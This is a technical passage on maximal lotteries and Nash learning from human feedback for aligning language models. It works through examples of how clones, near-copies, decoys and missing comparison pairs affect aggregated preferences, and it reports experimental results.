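$$M(y,z) = p(y \succ z) - p(z \succ y)$$

If some other response beats $y$, an opponent can exploit a player who always names $y$. That player may do better by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $q$ that no opponent can beat on average:

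$$\sum_{y} q(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } z$$

Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one quickly. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it all the probability.

### The lottery for the three-answer population

Procaccia and colleagues do not calculate a lottery for their counterexample, so we worked out these figures from their win rates. $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time, which gives margins of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.10. In a cycle of three, each response's probability in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two.

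| Response | Original set | With one copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| $b$ | 15% | 15% |
| $c$ and any copy, combined | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The copy ties with $c$ and has the same margins against $a$ and $b$. If an opponent names $a$ or $b$, only the combined probability of the two versions matters, and naming the copy gives the same result as naming $c$. Any split of the 42.5% between them is therefore a maximal lottery. The same reasoning applies to ten copies of $c$, or to copies of $a$, so the attack that lifted $c$ to first place with four copies of $a$ also fails.

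Decoys also fail to change the result. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that adding versions of a response doesn't change the probabilities of any other responses, as long as those versions do no better than the original against any opponent. The decoy that put $c$ first in the standard fit does worse than $c$ against every response, so it gets no probability and $c$ keeps its 42.5%.

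In the counterexample, this stability comes with a lower average value to the annotators, 2.30 for the lottery's answers compared with 2.53 for always giving $a$. By coincidence, 2.30 is also the value of $b$, the response that padding with $c$ promotes in the standard fit. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, of all methods that see only anonymous comparisons, the maximal lottery has the best worst-case guarantee on average value, up to small terms, though it is not necessarily the best choice for every population.

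### Training a model towards the lottery

Developers cannot list every possible response, so they cannot solve the game directly. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed training a language model to play it instead, a method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's two stages. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer the first response. The developer then trains the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery if annotators with no preference choose at random.

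Training usually works by self-play. In each round, a response earns its average win rate against the model's own current answers:

$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_t}\big[p(y \succ z)\big]$$

The standard fit also ranks responses by average win rate, but against opponents from the candidate set. This method samples opponents from the model, so copying a response in the data does not make it a more frequent opponent.

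Suppose the model starts by giving $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally often. Their average win rates are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so the first round favours $a$, as the standard fit would. Once $a$ becomes common, $c$ gains because it beats $a$, and then $b$ gains because it beats $c$. The policy can keep cycling like this, but its average over many rounds approaches the lottery. In theory, the model to use is therefore a mixture of the models from all the rounds.

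Padding could also shift the preference model's errors, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all pairs. If the model could instead store a separate win rate for each pair, extra votes against a copy of $c$ would not affect its estimate for $a$ against $b$. No published test appears to have measured the effect of padding on these errors.

The method also needs pairwise judgements. In the pet example, if each pick from the three-message list is split into pairs, "dog" beats each cat word, so the maximal lottery gives "dog" all the probability.

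### Red, blue and green

In the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, adding green switched the RLHF policy's answer from blue to red. The researchers also trained a copy of the same model with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), one of the methods that approach the maximal lottery. In each round the model named several colours, each colour was scored by its average win rate against the others, and training made the higher-scoring colours more likely. This policy answered blue nearly every time, with or without green. Blue beats each of the other colours 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on blue in both cases. With cyclic preferences, the RLHF policy settled on a single colour, while the SPO policy named each colour about a third of the time.

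The results match the theory, but the SPO policy had an easier task than it would have in practice. It used win rates from a table calculated from the 2,048 comparisons, whereas the RLHF policy relied on a trained reward model. Nobody can make such a table for paragraphs of text. The researchers also filled a tenth of each SPO batch with colours chosen evenly at random, so that the model kept trying all three. The experiment didn't test rewordings of the same answer, since green and red are different colours.

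### Near-copies can still move the lottery

Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original. They give no example, but we can adapt one that Delemazure uses for voting rules. It has two responses, $x$ and $y$, a reworded version $x'$ of $x$, and 1,001 annotators.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $x'$ | $x$ | $y$ |
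| 500 | $y$ | $x$ | $x'$ |
| 1 | $x'$ | $y$ | $x$ |

Without $x'$, $y$ beats $x$ by 501 votes to 500, so the lottery always gives $y$. All but one of the annotators rank $x'$ next to $x$, but $x'$ beats both $x$ and $y$ by 501 to 500, so the lottery always gives $x'$ once it is added. With a million annotators on each side instead of 500, $x'$ would be an even closer copy of $x$, and adding it would still switch the lottery entirely from $y$ to $x'$.

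The standard fit also puts $x'$ first, but its rewards differ by less than 0.003, so the trained model would give all three responses about as often as the starting model did. The lottery always picks $x'$ because of a one-vote lead.

In practice, developers soften this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{p(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

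where $p(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against the policy's own answers. With $\tau = 0.02$ and a starting model that gives $x$ and $y$ equally often, $y$ gets 51% instead of 100%. The penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, so an answer that it already gives in many wordings keeps some of that advantage.

Without such ties, adding a near-copy has much less effect. Suppose the three-answer population gains a version of $c$ that does one percentage point better against $a$ and is otherwise identical. The probability of $b$ rises from 15% to 18%, and the other two answers lose about a point each. The new version takes all of $c$'s probability, leaving the original with none. So the total probability of an idea is fairly stable, but a trivial difference between wordings can reduce one wording's probability to zero. The weighted MLE gives a stronger guarantee here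 because it limits how much a close enough copy can change any reward.

### Sensitivity to annotators and missing pairs

Khalaf and colleagues warn that a lottery can also change abruptly with the mix of annotators. In the three-answer population, suppose that the largest group grows and the other two shrink equally. The lottery gives $a$ and $c$ about half the probability each when the largest group's share is just below 45.5%, but gives $a$ all of it when the share is just above, because $a$ then beats both rivals. A supplier might therefore achieve more by influencing the choice of annotators than by adding paraphrases.

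Khalaf and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in votes from LMArena. The maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with speakers of some languages. They propose "robust lotteries", which maximize the worst result over a range of plausible user groups. The most cautious version spread probability over four models. It also reduced the gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on new votes from about 6 percentage points to 2.

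A supplier can use padding to exploit pairs that nobody has compared. Khalaf and colleagues set the margin of such a pair to zero, as if the two had tied. Suppose a supplier adds a copy of $c$ and collects honest votes only against $a$, which the copy beats. The copy then has no recorded defeat, because nobody has compared it with $b$, which beats $c$. Every maximal lottery now gives the copy at least 74% of the probability, compared with 42.5% for $c$ before. This does not violate the invariance to clones, because the copy's recorded margins differ from those of a clone. A developer can prevent this by requiring comparisons with every candidate, or by using a preference model that predicts the missing result from similar pairs.

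### The cost of having no score

A preference model can compare two responses but can't rate one alone. Choosing among 64 samples takes 64 evaluations with a reward model, but 2,016 with a preference model that compares every pair. Filters and monitoring tools that expect one number per response would need either a separate model or a fixed set of responses to compare against. Using a fixed set would again raise the question of which responses to include.

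Self-play also needs new responses in every round, whereas ordinary DPO can train on a stored dataset. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method. They divided about 64,000 prompts among three rounds and sampled five responses to each, or roughly 320,000 new responses in total.

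Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) avoid the training in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. They sample several responses to each prompt, compare every pair with a preference model and draw the final answer from the resulting lottery over the responses. If the preference model treats several wordings as identical, they count as one answer, whereas in best-of-$n$ selection each wording gets another chance at a high score by luck. A real preference model will judge the wordings slightly differently, and the lottery may then favour whichever one benefits most from the model's errors.

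### Performance on language tasks

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that, in the original NLHF experiments, one version won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model on text summaries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that the judge was another language model, PaLM 2.

With 64 samples per prompt, Hosseini and colleagues raised an eight-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 63% to about 73% on summaries, and from 24% to between 47% and 49% on UltraFeedback prompts. The summary result matched that of a version of the model trained with DPO, though on two other datasets. Each test used only 100 prompts, so a win rate could easily be off by several points.

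Their theory limits how badly the lottery can lose, but the limit grows as the least likely response under the starting model becomes rarer. Some paragraph-length answers are so improbable that the limit is too loose to be useful, and it requires far more than 64 samples.

Tsai and colleagues measured win rates against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Direct Nash Optimization |
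|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's biases. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses instead, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long, and the length adjustment may not fully correct for this. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They also found that changing the learning rate could shift win rates against an older opponent by 5 to 10 points, about as much as Llama's advantage over DPO.

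These results are little evidence about padding, because the practical method reintroduces scores. GPT-4o rates each response with a whole number from 0 to 6, and the method trains on pairs whose ratings differ by enough. Scores on one scale cannot form a cycle, so the ratings would lose the disagreement that the lottery is meant to represent. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. To protect against clones, a developer would have to keep the pairwise win rates throughout training, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did with their three colours.
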